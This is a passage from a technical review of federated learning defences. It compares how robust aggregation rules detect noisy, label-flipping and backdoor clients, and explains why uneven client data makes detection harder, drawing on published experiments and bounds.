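Missing the noisy clients on CIFAR-10 did no harm, though. Plain averaging, which kept them all, had an error of 30.0% with noisy images and 30.1% without. On the other three datasets, noisy inputs raised plain averaging's error by between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and AFA blocked every noisy client. So AFA missed noisy clients only where they did not increase the error. We would expect this when the server compares whole models, because including a client whose model is close to the healthy ones moves the average only slightly, and the predictions barely change unless the shift is in a particularly harmful direction.

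Noisy images can do more harm than they did in the AFA paper. Kirilenko and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images of 30% of their clients, the same share as in that paper. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3% to 53.3% on Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs from six medical centres. On a set of handwritten characters, it fell by only 1.6 points. Their clients held different mixes of data, and without noise their model was more accurate than the AFA paper's, so it may have had more accuracy to lose.

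They also tested a defence that uses only the clients' updates. The server computes the coordinate-wise median of the updates and scores each client's update on its direction relative to the median, its distance from the median, and whether its length is unusual. The scores of similar clients influence one another, and the server reduces the weight of clients with low scores. The defence recovered 3.3 of the 7.0 lost points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of the 15.0 on the skin-lesion images. The noise therefore left some trace in the updates, but not enough for a full recovery.

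The harm is greater when most clients have bad images. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) corrupted all the images of 15 out of 20 clients with blur, low contrast and similar defects. With IID data, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 54.8% on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell by only about four points.

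If most clients were corrupted, comparing each client with the majority would be useless. Li and colleagues instead use the length of the gradients, which each client records for every batch in the first round and sends with its model. The server sorts the clients into two clusters and labels the one with the higher values clean and the other noisy. On Fashion-MNIST, with five noisy clients out of 20, the gradient lengths of the two groups were clearly separate. The method relies on clients reporting honestly, which is a reasonable assumption for accidental faults but not for attacks. It also always forms two clusters, so it would label some clients noisy even if all of them had good images.

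### Damaged pathology images

Corrupted data is sometimes easier to detect than corrupted parameters, as it was for two of the four methods tested in the pathology experiments of Konstantin and colleagues. Ten clients trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on about 70,000 patches of tissue from colorectal cancer patients. The patches belong to nine classes, and every client received an equal random share. Three bad clients added Gaussian noise to their updates, reversed the direction of the updates, or trained on images with artificial blood cells and grease spots.

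The paper's own method, ASMR, compares clients by the angles between their models. Let $\bar D(p)$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from client $p$ to all the others. The outlier factor of client $p$ among $K$ clients is

$$\mathrm{OF}(p) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{o\neq p}\frac{\bar D(p)}{\bar D(o)}.$$

A typical client has a factor near 1, and a client twice as far from the others as is typical has a factor near 2. The server sorts the clients by this factor, finds the largest gap between neighbours in the list, and rejects every client above it. The server therefore doesn't need to know how many clients are bad. But any list has a largest gap, so the server would reject at least one client even in a round when all were healthy.

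Konstantin and colleagues compared ASMR with Multi-Krum, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) and clustered federated learning (CFL). DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and rejects those furthest along it. CFL splits the clients into groups with similar updates. Multi-Krum and DnC had an advantage because they were given the number of bad clients, which was three.

| Method | Noise in the update caught | Reversed update caught | Damaged images caught |
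|---|---|---|---|
| ASMR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DnC | 87% | 100% | 91% |
| CFL | 51% | 100% | 100% |

With every method, clients that had trained on damaged images were at least as easy to find as those that had added noise. CFL found all the clients with damaged images but only half of those that had added noise. The difference was smaller for DnC, but in the same direction.

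The strength of each corruption explains this result. Konstantin and colleagues chose the noise so that, without a defence, it reduced the global model's performance by 20–30%. They chose the image damage to reduce performance by 50–60%, and the reversed updates made the model no better than chance. They expected more harmful updates to be easier to detect, and the results for CFL and DnC agree. So noise in the parameters is easy to detect because it is large, and when an experimenter reduces it, clients that train on bad data can be easier to detect than clients that add noise.

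These clients had correct labels, so the experiment does not test *FedRAD*'s malicious clients directly. It also used IID data, which makes all three kinds of client easier to find.

### A backdoor that shows only in the early rounds

Detection rates averaged over a whole training run can also hide changes over time. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Bilgin, 2021) followed ten clients' models round by round while some of the clients tried to insert a backdoor. The malicious clients labelled CIFAR-10 images of cars with stripes as birds, kept the correct labels on their other images, and then trained normally. This attack is closer to *FedRAD*'s malicious client than most backdoor attacks are, because only the labels are corrupted.

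In each round, Bilgin measured the largest difference between a client's parameters and the global model it had started from. The malicious client stood out only in the biases of the last layer. The gradients of these biases depend directly on the size of the error and are not multiplied by a feature that may be small.

When one client was malicious and striped cars made up a third of its data, its biases changed much more than those of healthy clients in the first round. The difference then shrank, and by about round 7 the malicious client looked like the others. The attack was also failing, since the global model still recognised the striped cars correctly most of the time.

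Bilgin then split the same amount of bad data between two clients, so that it made up a sixth of each client's data. The two clients became indistinguishable from healthy clients sooner, by about round 5, and the backdoor was more successful. With five malicious clients out of ten, there was no visible difference in any round, and the backdoor worked better still. The attack became harder to see as it became more harmful, the opposite of what happened with the noisy images in the AFA paper. Noisy images push the clients' models in no common direction, while several clients with the same backdoor push the global model the same way until their models no longer differ noticeably from it.

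The share of bad data mattered too. When all the malicious client's images were striped cars with the wrong label, its biases stood out by about the same amount in every round. When only one image in ten was bad, the difference disappeared by about round 6, and with one in 50 it was much smaller from the start. Bilgin attributes this to the client averaging gradients over each batch, so that its correctly labelled images dilute the effect of the others. The clients in the *FedRAD* experiments mislabelled nine digits out of ten, so they resemble the first case, in which the attacker remains visible.

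The results changed again at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the usual setting. The malicious client's biases rose and fell sharply for most of the training. The backdoor reached 100% accuracy, and the model still did well on its main task. Whenever the healthy clients began to undo the backdoor, the malicious client's errors grew and its updates became unusual again.

A server that uses only the latest round could therefore miss an attacker it would have caught earlier, and one that keeps evidence from earlier rounds, as AFA does, has an advantage. However, Bilgin plotted these differences without setting a threshold for rejecting clients, so the study does not show how many attackers a server would catch or how many healthy clients it would wrongly reject.

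### Recent detection rates by type of attack

Newer experiments compare detection across several attacks, and clients with wrong labels are rarely the hardest to detect. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests its detector with 10% to 40% malicious clients, using label flipping and five attacks that manipulate the update itself. "A Little Is Enough" shifts every parameter by an amount small enough to stay within the healthy clients' natural spread. In Mimic, the attackers all copy one healthy client. Min-Max pushes the update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every healthy update within the largest distance between any two healthy updates.

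On synthetic data, the detector found essentially all the clients that used label flipping, "A Little Is Enough" or Mimic, but it was less effective against Min-Max. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled by sentiment, it scored about 0.95 against label flipping and about 1.0 against "A Little Is Enough" and Mimic. So on that dataset, clients that honestly trained on wrong labels were slightly harder to detect than clients that designed their updates to look ordinary.

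The order of difficulty also depends on the detector. Lomar, a rival method in the same tests, had a perfect score against four of the crafted attacks, including Min-Max, but its score fell below 0.60 against another, STATOPT, when 40% of the clients were malicious.

Some detectors find label flippers without looking for unusual parameters. *AntiFLipper* uses the accuracy that clients report on their own data. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with 40% of clients malicious, it found every attacker that had flipped all its labels, with no false alarms. Even so, the trained model's accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points higher than with the best rival (72.0% against 69.2%).

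*Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) directly compares wrong labels and noisy images, but it uses signals from the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The signals are the *loss*, which is high when a prediction disagrees with the label, and *uncertainty*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes, whatever the label is. The loss was better at finding clients with persistently flipped labels. Uncertainty was better at finding clients with noisy images, but its advantage became clear only as more clients were corrupted.

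The experiments measure detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted client receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A good AUC between clients can be misleading because clients also differ in their data, and the detector may be detecting those differences instead of the corruption. The paper therefore also measures whether each signal can separate corrupted examples from clean ones within a single client, where differences between clients cannot affect the result.

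## Why is detection harder when clients hold different kinds of data?

Robust rules can fail on uneven data even when every client is healthy. Sturluson and colleagues ran their 30 MNIST clients, all healthy, first with an even split of the data and then with two Dirichlet splits. The table gives the percentage of test images the final model misclassified, with the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

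| Rule | IID | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5.24 ± 0.07 | 5.68 ± 0.11 | 9.13 ± 0.82 |
| COMED | 5.30 ± 0.08 | 6.38 ± 0.18 | 81.15 ± 12.94 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.68 ± 0.16 | 7.63 ± 0.62 | 40.93 ± 13.51 |
| AFA | 5.28 ± 0.17 | 5.94 ± 0.16 | 10.36 ± 0.96 |
| FedMGDA+ | 6.28 ± 0.25 | 12.15 ± 5.39 | 21.12 ± 3.84 |

At α = 0.1 with no attackers, COMED's error was almost nine times that of plain averaging. AFA's error stayed close to that of plain averaging, but Sturluson and colleagues report that both AFA and FedMGDA+ blocked some healthy clients, which left the model with less data to learn from.

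A small example shows why the median fails. Suppose ten clients each hold a different digit, and the untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The gradient for a digit's output bias is the predicted probability minus the label, so it is −0.9 for the client that holds the digit and +0.1 for the other nine. For every digit, the average of these ten values is 0, but the median is +0.1, the value from the clients without that digit. All ten biases then fall by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. At α = 0.1, about two in three of the 30 clients hold fewer than 20 images of any given digit, so the median value usually comes from a client with hardly any images of that digit.

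Multi-Krum probably fails for a related reason. The class-by-class split also makes the clients' datasets differ in size. At α = 0.1 they average 2,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 1,700. A client with few images takes few training steps and stays near the global model, so it has close neighbours and a good Krum score. Clients with many images move further from the global model and are more likely to be excluded.

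### Wrong labels on uneven data

The next table gives the errors with ten malicious clients, which set all their labels to 0.

| Rule | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.87 ± 30.66 | 38.09 ± 27.79 |
| COMED | 48.51 ± 21.52 | 90.08 ± 0.40 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.82 ± 2.19 | 60.78 ± 15.24 |
| AFA | 90.20 ± 0.00 | 90.20 ± 0.00 |
| FedMGDA+ | 90.20 ± 0.00 | 90.20 ± 0.00 |

Errors do not rise steadily as the data become less even. Plain averaging had a 17% error on IID data and did worst at the middle level of unevenness. Multi-Krum had a 31% error on IID data and did best at that level.

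The standard deviations are also very large, because a run tends either to withstand the attack or to end with a model that classifies every image as a 0, which gives an error of 90.20%. Four runs at 90.20% and one at 13.55% would give exactly the mean and standard deviation in the table for plain averaging at α = 0.5. With five runs per setting, the difference between 75% and 38% could easily be chance.

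On uneven data, AFA did worse than plain averaging because it collapsed in all ten runs, while plain averaging collapsed in only some. It had probably removed healthy clients, as with FedMGDA+ on IID data. Sturluson and colleagues attribute the failures of Multi-Krum, AFA and FedMGDA+ to the similarity between malicious and healthy models.

COMED's error at α = 0.1 is weak evidence for that explanation because it was already 81% without any attackers. The results at α = 0.5 are easier to interpret. COMED's error was 6.38% with no bad clients, 6.44% with ten faulty clients and 48.51% with ten malicious ones, as the *FedRAD* claim predicts. Multi-Krum again had the opposite pattern, with an error of 90.37% for faulty clients and 10.82% for malicious ones.

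Uneven data also make wrong labels more harmful, whether or not the server can detect them. With an even split, the ten malicious clients hold a third of the images of every digit. With a Dirichlet split, their share still averages a third but varies by digit. The chance that they hold more than half of a given digit's images is about 9% at α = 0.5 and 25% at α = 0.1. If they do, more of that digit's images are labeled 0 than are labeled correctly, and even a model trained on all the clients' pooled data would learn the wrong label.

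### A client with only zeros and a client that labels everything zero

A malicious client sometimes sends almost the same update as a healthy client with unusual data. The table shows the output-bias gradients of four clients when the model still gives every digit a probability of 0.1.

| Client | Gradient for 0 | Gradient for 7 | Gradient for each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, equal numbers of all ten digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
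| Healthy, only 0s | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Healthy, only 7s | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Malicious, all ten digits, every label set to 0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The malicious client and the healthy client with only 0s have identical gradients, so their cosine similarity is 1. The two healthy clients that each hold a single digit have a cosine similarity of about −0.11. A server that grouped clients by similarity would put the malicious client with a healthy one and separate the healthy clients from each other.

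Compared with the biases, the last layer's weights add only information about the average features of a client's images. When a client gives all its images the same label and the predictions are uniform, the gradient for a digit's weights is that digit's bias gradient multiplied by the average feature vector of the client's images. The malicious client's weight gradients differ from the healthy zero-holder's only because its average includes the features of other digits. The cosine similarity between the two clients' gradients over all the last-layer weights therefore equals the cosine similarity between the average features of a 0 and the average features of all digits.

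Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into 0, so their features are never negative. In these networks, the similarity between the malicious client and the healthy client with only 0s cannot fall below 0. The similarity between the healthy clients with only 0s and only 7s cannot rise above 0, because it is −0.11 times the similarity of their features. Training also passes the same error signal back to the earlier layers for the malicious client and the healthy client with only 0s, so their updates to those layers also differ only because their images differ.

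Jebreel and colleagues suggest that a server could work out which classes a client holds from the signs of these gradients, which are negative for classes it holds and positive for the others. This method misidentifies the malicious client in the table as an honest client that holds only 0s.

The two clients become easier to tell apart as the model improves. A good model recognises the honest client's 0s, so that client's errors nearly vanish. The malicious client holds equal numbers of all ten digits, so the model's predicted probability of a 0 still averages about 0.1 over its images, and its bias gradients stay near −0.9 and +0.1. But ten attackers out of 30 can prevent the model from becoming good. AFA is especially vulnerable to early mistakes because it can permanently block a client after about six rounds.

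### When no test on parameters can work

The example illustrates a general limit. A malicious client sends $\mathrm{Train}(w_t, \tilde D_k)$, where $\tilde D_k$ is its mislabelled dataset. If an honest client could have had the same dataset, it would have sent the same parameters, given the same random choices during training, so no test that uses only the parameters can distinguish the two clients.

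When the parameters overlap only partly, the limit is a matter of degree. Let $P$ be the distribution of the parameters that healthy clients send and $Q$ the distribution of those that malicious clients send. For any test,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false rejection rate} \le \max_S \big(Q(S) - P(S)\big),$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of possible parameters. The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

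A server can have good detection rates and still exclude data the model needs. Suppose one healthy client in ten holds only examples of the digit 0, and malicious clients send the same parameters as these clients. A server that rejects those parameters catches every malicious client and wrongly rejects only 10% of the healthy ones. But if the remaining clients hold few 0s, the model never learns to recognize that digit.

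In digit recognition, people agree on the labels, so no honest client would hold a 7 labelled 0. A malicious client that does can be mistaken for an honest one only to the extent that its parameters don't reveal what the images were. In medicine, the two can be impossible to tell apart from their parameters, because honest hospitals may use different diagnostic thresholds, and a malicious one could produce the same records by changing labels.

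Peng and colleagues prove a version of this limit for every method that doesn't know in advance which clients are bad. Their proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same updates. Suppose seven of ten hospitals have data that favour one model and three have data that favour another. In the first situation, the three are malicious and the seven are honest. In the second, the three are honest hospitals with different patients, and three of the seven are malicious. The server produces the same model in both situations because it receives the same updates. But the honest hospitals' average goal differs between the two, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them.

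The size of the error depends on three quantities. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients, $\xi$ the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $A$, as before, the same distance for poisoned clients. At any model, the honest gradients in the two situations differ by $\delta\min(A,\xi)$, so in at least one of them the gradient is at least half that long. A gradient of 0 would mean that training had reached its goal. For any method there is therefore a case in which the average squared length of the gradient during training is at least

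$$\frac{\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)}{8}.$$

The bound approaches 0 as $\xi$ approaches 0. If honest clients all send nearly the same update, the two situations cannot both occur, and the server can safely blame the minority.

When data is uneven, a server needs another assumption to separate malicious clients from honest ones. Jebreel and colleagues assume that there are fewer attackers than honest clients who hold the class the attackers imitate. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) instead assumes that honest clients behave more consistently over time. It compares each client's update only with that client's previous one, so a client with rare data is not penalized for differing from the rest. The server loses trust in a client when its updates change a lot in direction or size, and drops it if two consecutive updates have a negative cosine similarity.

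KeTS beat the best of four other defences by an average of more than 24% on MNIST and 14% on Fashion-MNIST, against six attacks that craft the update directly. Its assumption that healthy clients are consistent from round to round looks less helpful against wrong labels, because a client that trains normally on the same mislabelled data every round should be about as consistent as a healthy one.

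### Healthy clients stop forming a cluster

Similarity checks rely on healthy clients' updates being close together. *AntiFLipper* describes how honest updates point in different directions when clients hold different data, which makes closeness a weaker signal.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* by plotting the updates of 20 clients training on Fashion-MNIST, along the three directions in which the updates varied most. With IID data and no attack, the clients lay close together. When five clients relabelled two types of clothing as a third, still with IID data, the honest clients stayed together and the attackers were visibly separate. With uneven data, where 90% of each client's images came from its own group of classes, the honest clients were also far from one another, and the attackers no longer stood out. The comparison is visual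 and gives no detection rate.

They also measured the damage on MNIST, with five of the 20 clients relabelling 5s as 8s. On IID data, models trained with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean classified between 56% and 60% of the 5s correctly. Plain averaging without an attack reached 60%, since the model was simple and 5s were hard for it to classify. On uneven data, the figure was at most 2% for all three rules.

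They also recognised none of the 9s, although the attack did not involve 9s. On IID data they had recognised at least 83% of them. Uneven data alone probably caused this loss, just as it ruined COMED's model in the *FedRAD* experiments. Li and colleagues did not test the rules on uneven data without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the damage to the 5s had the same cause.

When data was spread unevenly across clients, attackers kept some influence even under FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one that it trains on a small clean dataset. The five attackers still had 10% of the total weight at iteration 100, compared with 25% under equal weighting. On IID data, FLTrust had reduced their weight to 0 by iteration 90.

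Jebreel and colleagues looked at updates in the same way. With the same network, malicious updates stood out when the MNIST data were IID but were harder to see when the data were non-IID (α = 1).

Jebreel and colleagues then tested the extreme case, in which each of 100 clients held a single digit. Ten clients held 7s and ten held 1s, and four of the clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s. The researchers plotted only the parts of the updates for the digits 7 and 1. The clients formed one cluster per digit, except that the four attackers had their own small cluster, very close to the honest clients with 1s. Both groups were training the model to predict 1, and the attackers differed mainly because they were also training it not to predict 7 on images of 7s.

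When two clusters push hardest on the same digit, Jebreel and colleagues treat the smaller one as malicious. This assumes that honest clients with that digit outnumber the attackers. The rule easily identifies four attackers when ten honest clients hold 1s. If all ten clients with 7s had been malicious and only six honest clients had held 1s, it would have rejected the honest six. The method also rejects any client that belongs to no cluster, so it would reject an honest client that was the only one with its digit.

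The single-digit experiment confirms that the median can fail without attackers. Jebreel and colleagues measured how much accuracy on 7s fluctuated during training by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With no attackers, this ratio was 0.27 for plain averaging and 2.50 for the median. FoolsGold also performed poorly, because it penalises similar updates and honest clients with the same digit send them.

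### Honest clients that look like outliers

On uneven data, a detection rule may reject honest clients or choose an attacker whose update lies in the middle. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains how Krum can make both mistakes. When α is much smaller than 1, honest updates form several separate groups. Krum may switch between the groups from one round to the next, or mistake an attack that lies between them for the honest consensus. *ProDiGy* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty to differences among honest gradients, which make it easier for attackers to hide.

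Two papers question whether a server should remove outliers. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) notes that similarity between clients can usually expose outliers when their data are homogeneous, but may be absent when their data are heterogeneous. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) warns that removing outliers from heterogeneous data may make the model worse.

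Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the drawbacks of Byzantine-robust aggregation with real hospital data instead of artificial splits. The three datasets covered heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions in six centres. Malkani tested rules including COMED, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, in versions that account for dataset size and versions that ignore it.

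The median, the trimmed mean and similar rules that ignored institution size gave the least influence to the institution with the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training data. For breast cancer and skin lesions, it tended to be the larger institutions. Robust rules therefore don't always favour big hospitals, and a hospital can lose influence because it contributes a lot of data that the others lack.

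To isolate the damage from an attack, Malkani compared three runs for each hospital: one in which every hospital was honest, one in which that hospital attacked, and one in which it was absent and the others trained on exactly the same batches of data as before. The difference between the honest run and the run without the hospital is the value of its data, and any further loss in the attacked run is the damage from the attack.

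When the largest hospital attacked, most of the accuracy lost by rules that ignored dataset size was due to the absence of that hospital's honest data. On the heart data, the missing data reduced accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points, while the attack changed it by less than 3 points. On the skin data, the missing data reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack by 2.3 to 3.8. These figures are averages over several attacks, including label flipping and added noise. The losses from missing data also indicate how much accuracy a false alarm would remove, because a server that wrongly rejects the largest hospital loses the same data.

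Weighting hospitals by their amount of data avoids this loss, but the median then offers no protection against an attacker that holds more than half the data. One hospital holds 53.4% of the skin images, so the weighted median of every parameter is that hospital's own value, and the global model is identical to its model. Weighted rules of this kind lost between 16.1 and 25.1 points to the attack itself.

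Younesi and colleagues also object that fixed thresholds can permanently exclude honest clients with rare data or temporary network problems. They instead keep suspicious clients at a reduced weight, so wrongly flagging an honest client does less harm. This also leaves some influence to any attacker that the server cannot tell from an unusual honest client.

### When plain averaging beats the robust rules

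If robust rules discard useful data and miss many malicious clients, a server might do better with no defence. Peng and colleagues proved that this can happen when attackers only change labels. Write $g$ for the average honest gradient and $\tilde g$ for the average poisoned one. Averaging all the clients gives

$$(1-\delta)g + \delta\tilde g = g + \delta(\tilde g - g),$$

which is at most $\delta A$ away from the honest average.

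They describe a robust rule by a constant $\rho$, such that its output is never more than $\rho\xi$ from the honest average. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or below 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. When fewer than a third of the clients are poisoned, plain averaging therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have if

$$A < \frac{\xi}{1-2\delta}.$$

$A$ must be less than 1.25 times $\xi$ when 10% of the clients are poisoned, but can be up to 2.5 times $\xi$ when 30% are. The condition gets easier to meet as the share of attackers grows, because the guarantee for robust rules worsens faster than the guarantee for the average.

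The theorems extend this comparison to a whole training run. During training, the average squared gradient falls to a level of order $\delta^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule. If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the level for plain averaging matches the lower bound from the two indistinguishable situations up to a constant factor, so no method that has to treat clients without knowing who they are can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

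The result assumes that attackers change only labels, which keeps $A$ limited. It also requires honest data uneven enough that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, which Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression when each class belongs to a single honest client. All clients must hold the same number of examples and send the server a running average of their gradients after each small step, whereas federated clients usually train for several epochs before sending an update. The theorems compare worst-case guarantees, so a robust rule may still do better in a particular case.

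Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST with ten clients, one of which changed each label $b$ to $9-b$. The table gives a small neural network's accuracy in percent. Centred clipping (CC) limits how far any update can lie from a reference point, FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and LFighter is the defence of Jebreel and colleagues.

| Split | Labels flipped by the bad client | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | CC | FABA | LFighter |
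|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | none | 94.4 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| α = 1 | all | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| α = 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| α = 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| α = 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| α = 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| α = 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
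| α = 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

Plain averaging was best in every test at α = 0.01, and at α = 0.03 unless the client flipped all its labels. When the client flipped all its labels at α = 0.1, FABA and LFighter scored about 11 points higher than plain averaging. Sturluson and colleagues call this split "very non-IID", but it was not uneven enough to make averaging the best choice, at least with one attacker in ten. With only healthy clients, the trimmed mean scored 14 points below plain averaging at α = 0.01, which again shows that robust rules can reduce performance.

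In the most extreme split, each client held one digit, and plain averaging was again the best method. None of the methods matched training without an attack. The bad client had the only images of its digit, so no correctly labelled examples of that digit remained. On IID data with softmax regression, the simplest model tested, plain averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules.

The *FedRAD* results agree only in part. At α = 0.1 with ten malicious clients, plain averaging had the lowest error of the five rules in the table above, at 38%. At α = 0.5, Multi-Krum had an error of 11%, compared with 75% for plain averaging.

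The same argument applies to networks without a central server, where each client averages its model with its neighbours' models. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) again gave ten clients one digit each and had one flip its labels. A weighted average worked equally well on two differently shaped networks, but five robust rules did worse than it on one of them. They prove that the network's shape affects the error of robust rules but not that of the weighted average. When data are sufficiently uneven, averaging can outperform robust rules if bad clients make up a larger share of some honest client's neighbours than of the whole network, or if the links among honest clients are few or broken.

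Plain averaging does not identify bad clients, and its guarantee no longer holds when a client sends something other than the result of training. A faulty client's noise has no limit like $A$. In the *FedRAD* experiments, plain averaging had an error of about 90% with ten faulty clients, however evenly the data was split. A server can rely on averaging against malicious clients only if it has some other way to keep faulty ones out.

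## Does it help to compare only some of the parameters?

Relabelling 7s as 1s directly changes only two rows of a network's last layer, and ordinary differences between healthy clients in the other parameters can hide that change. A server could therefore compare only the parameters that wrong labels affect most. In large networks, this exposes malicious clients that a comparison of whole models misses. It works much less well when the clients' data are very uneven, because an honest client's unusual mix of classes changes the same few parameters.

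### Finding the rows that a flip changed

LFighter, the defence of Jebreel and colleagues, looks for the two classes involved in a flip without knowing them in advance. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. Subtract each client's model from the global model and divide by the learning rate, which gives the client's accumulated gradient. Keep only the last layer.
2. For each class, measure the length of the gradient in that class's row and add up the lengths over all clients. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspects.
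3. Keep only those two rows from each client and sort the clients into two clusters with *k-means*, a standard method that puts each point with the nearest cluster centre.
4. Decide which cluster is bad, discard its clients and average the rest.

Step 2 works because honest and malicious clients push these two rows in opposite directions, so the errors there stay large while the errors for other classes shrink. In ResNet-18, the two rows contain 1,026 of about 11 million parameters.

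For step 4, the server finds the largest angle between each client's gradient and any other in its cluster, and averages these angles over the cluster. A small average means a tight cluster. Each cluster's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{clients in the cluster}}{\text{all clients}} \times \text{average largest angle},$$

and the server rejects the cluster with the lower score, which is the smaller or tighter one. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are malicious and k-means separates them perfectly. Their score is 0.4 times their average angle, and the healthy clients' score is 0.6 times theirs. The server rejects the right cluster unless the malicious clients' angle is more than 1.5 times as large as the healthy clients'. Clients that flip the same labels usually send similar updates, so this margin should be enough. If exactly half the clients are malicious, the choice depends only on which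 cluster is tighter.

K-means always returns two clusters, so the server rejects some clients in every round, even when all of them are healthy.

Jebreel and colleagues use a different procedure when each client holds a single class. The server picks the two longest rows for each client separately, then groups the clients with *HDBSCAN*, which determines the number of clusters automatically and marks isolated points as outliers. The server rejects the outliers and, as described earlier, the smaller of any two clusters that push hardest on the same class.

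The server must know which procedure to use. It can look at a plot of the gradients, ask clients which classes they hold, or infer the classes from the signs of the bias gradients. A split with α = 0.1 fits neither procedure well, because most clients hold several classes in very unequal amounts. Jebreel and colleagues tested only IID data, a split with α = 1, and single-class clients.

### Results with one flipped class

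The experiments compared LFighter with plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, with up to half the clients malicious. On MNIST, 100 clients trained a network of about 22,000 parameters, and the attackers relabelled 7s as 1s. With IID data, every defence except FoolsGold withstood up to 40% attackers, so LFighter offered little advantage. At 50%, only LFighter and Multi-Krum withstood the attack.

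Comparing only the last layer helped in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, 20 clients trained ResNet-18 and the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. With IID data, only LFighter and FoolsGold, which both look only at the last layer, stayed effective as the number of attackers grew. With non-IID data (α = 1), only LFighter stayed effective. With 40% attackers at α = 1, accuracy on dogs fluctuated during training by 0.15 times its mean with LFighter, 0.28 with plain averaging and 0.45 with Multi-Krum. With no attackers, the ratio was 0.14 for both LFighter and plain averaging, so rejecting a cluster every round did not make training noticeably less stable.

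LFighter also did well on IMDB, a set of film reviews that clients classify as positive or negative, with IID data and a network of about 12 million parameters. FoolsGold did just as well. With two classes, every parameter in the last layer is relevant to the label flip, so LFighter gains nothing by selecting only some of the layer's rows.

Correctly labeled data can also dilute the signs of an attack in a client's update, and comparing fewer parameters doesn't remove this dilution. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested label flipping against FLTrust, which compares each client's whole update with a trusted one. At least 64% of each attacker's data still had correct labels, so its updates agreed with the trusted one in most directions, and FLTrust still gave them some weight in the average.

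### Why the last layer also shows honest differences

The ten networks that Yaldiz and colleagues compared differed most in their last layers, even though all of them had correct labels. They attribute this to the clients' different mixes of digits, and the gradient formula shows why. In the first training step, a client's gradient for the output bias of class $i$ is

$$\bar p_i - \pi_i,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the share of the client's images labelled $i$. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so the gradients differ between clients only through their label shares.

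If a tenth of a client's images are 7s and it relabels them all as 1s, the share labelled 1 rises by 0.1, the share labelled 7 falls by 0.1, and the bias gradients for those two classes each shift by 0.1. The table compares this shift with how much a digit's share normally varies among healthy clients. The IID row assumes 2,000 images per client, and the other rows are approximations for a class-by-class Dirichlet split.

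| Split | Standard deviation of a digit's share among healthy clients | Shift from the flip, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 0.007 | 15 |
| α = 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With IID data, the label flip clearly shows in the compared parameters, but at α = 0.1 the change it causes is smaller than the typical difference between two healthy clients, many of which have almost no 7s in their data.

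The spread narrows as the model improves, because honest clients' errors shrink while this malicious client's bias gradients stay near ±0.1. Uneven data should therefore harm last-layer comparisons less on an easy task like MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where the model keeps making many mistakes.

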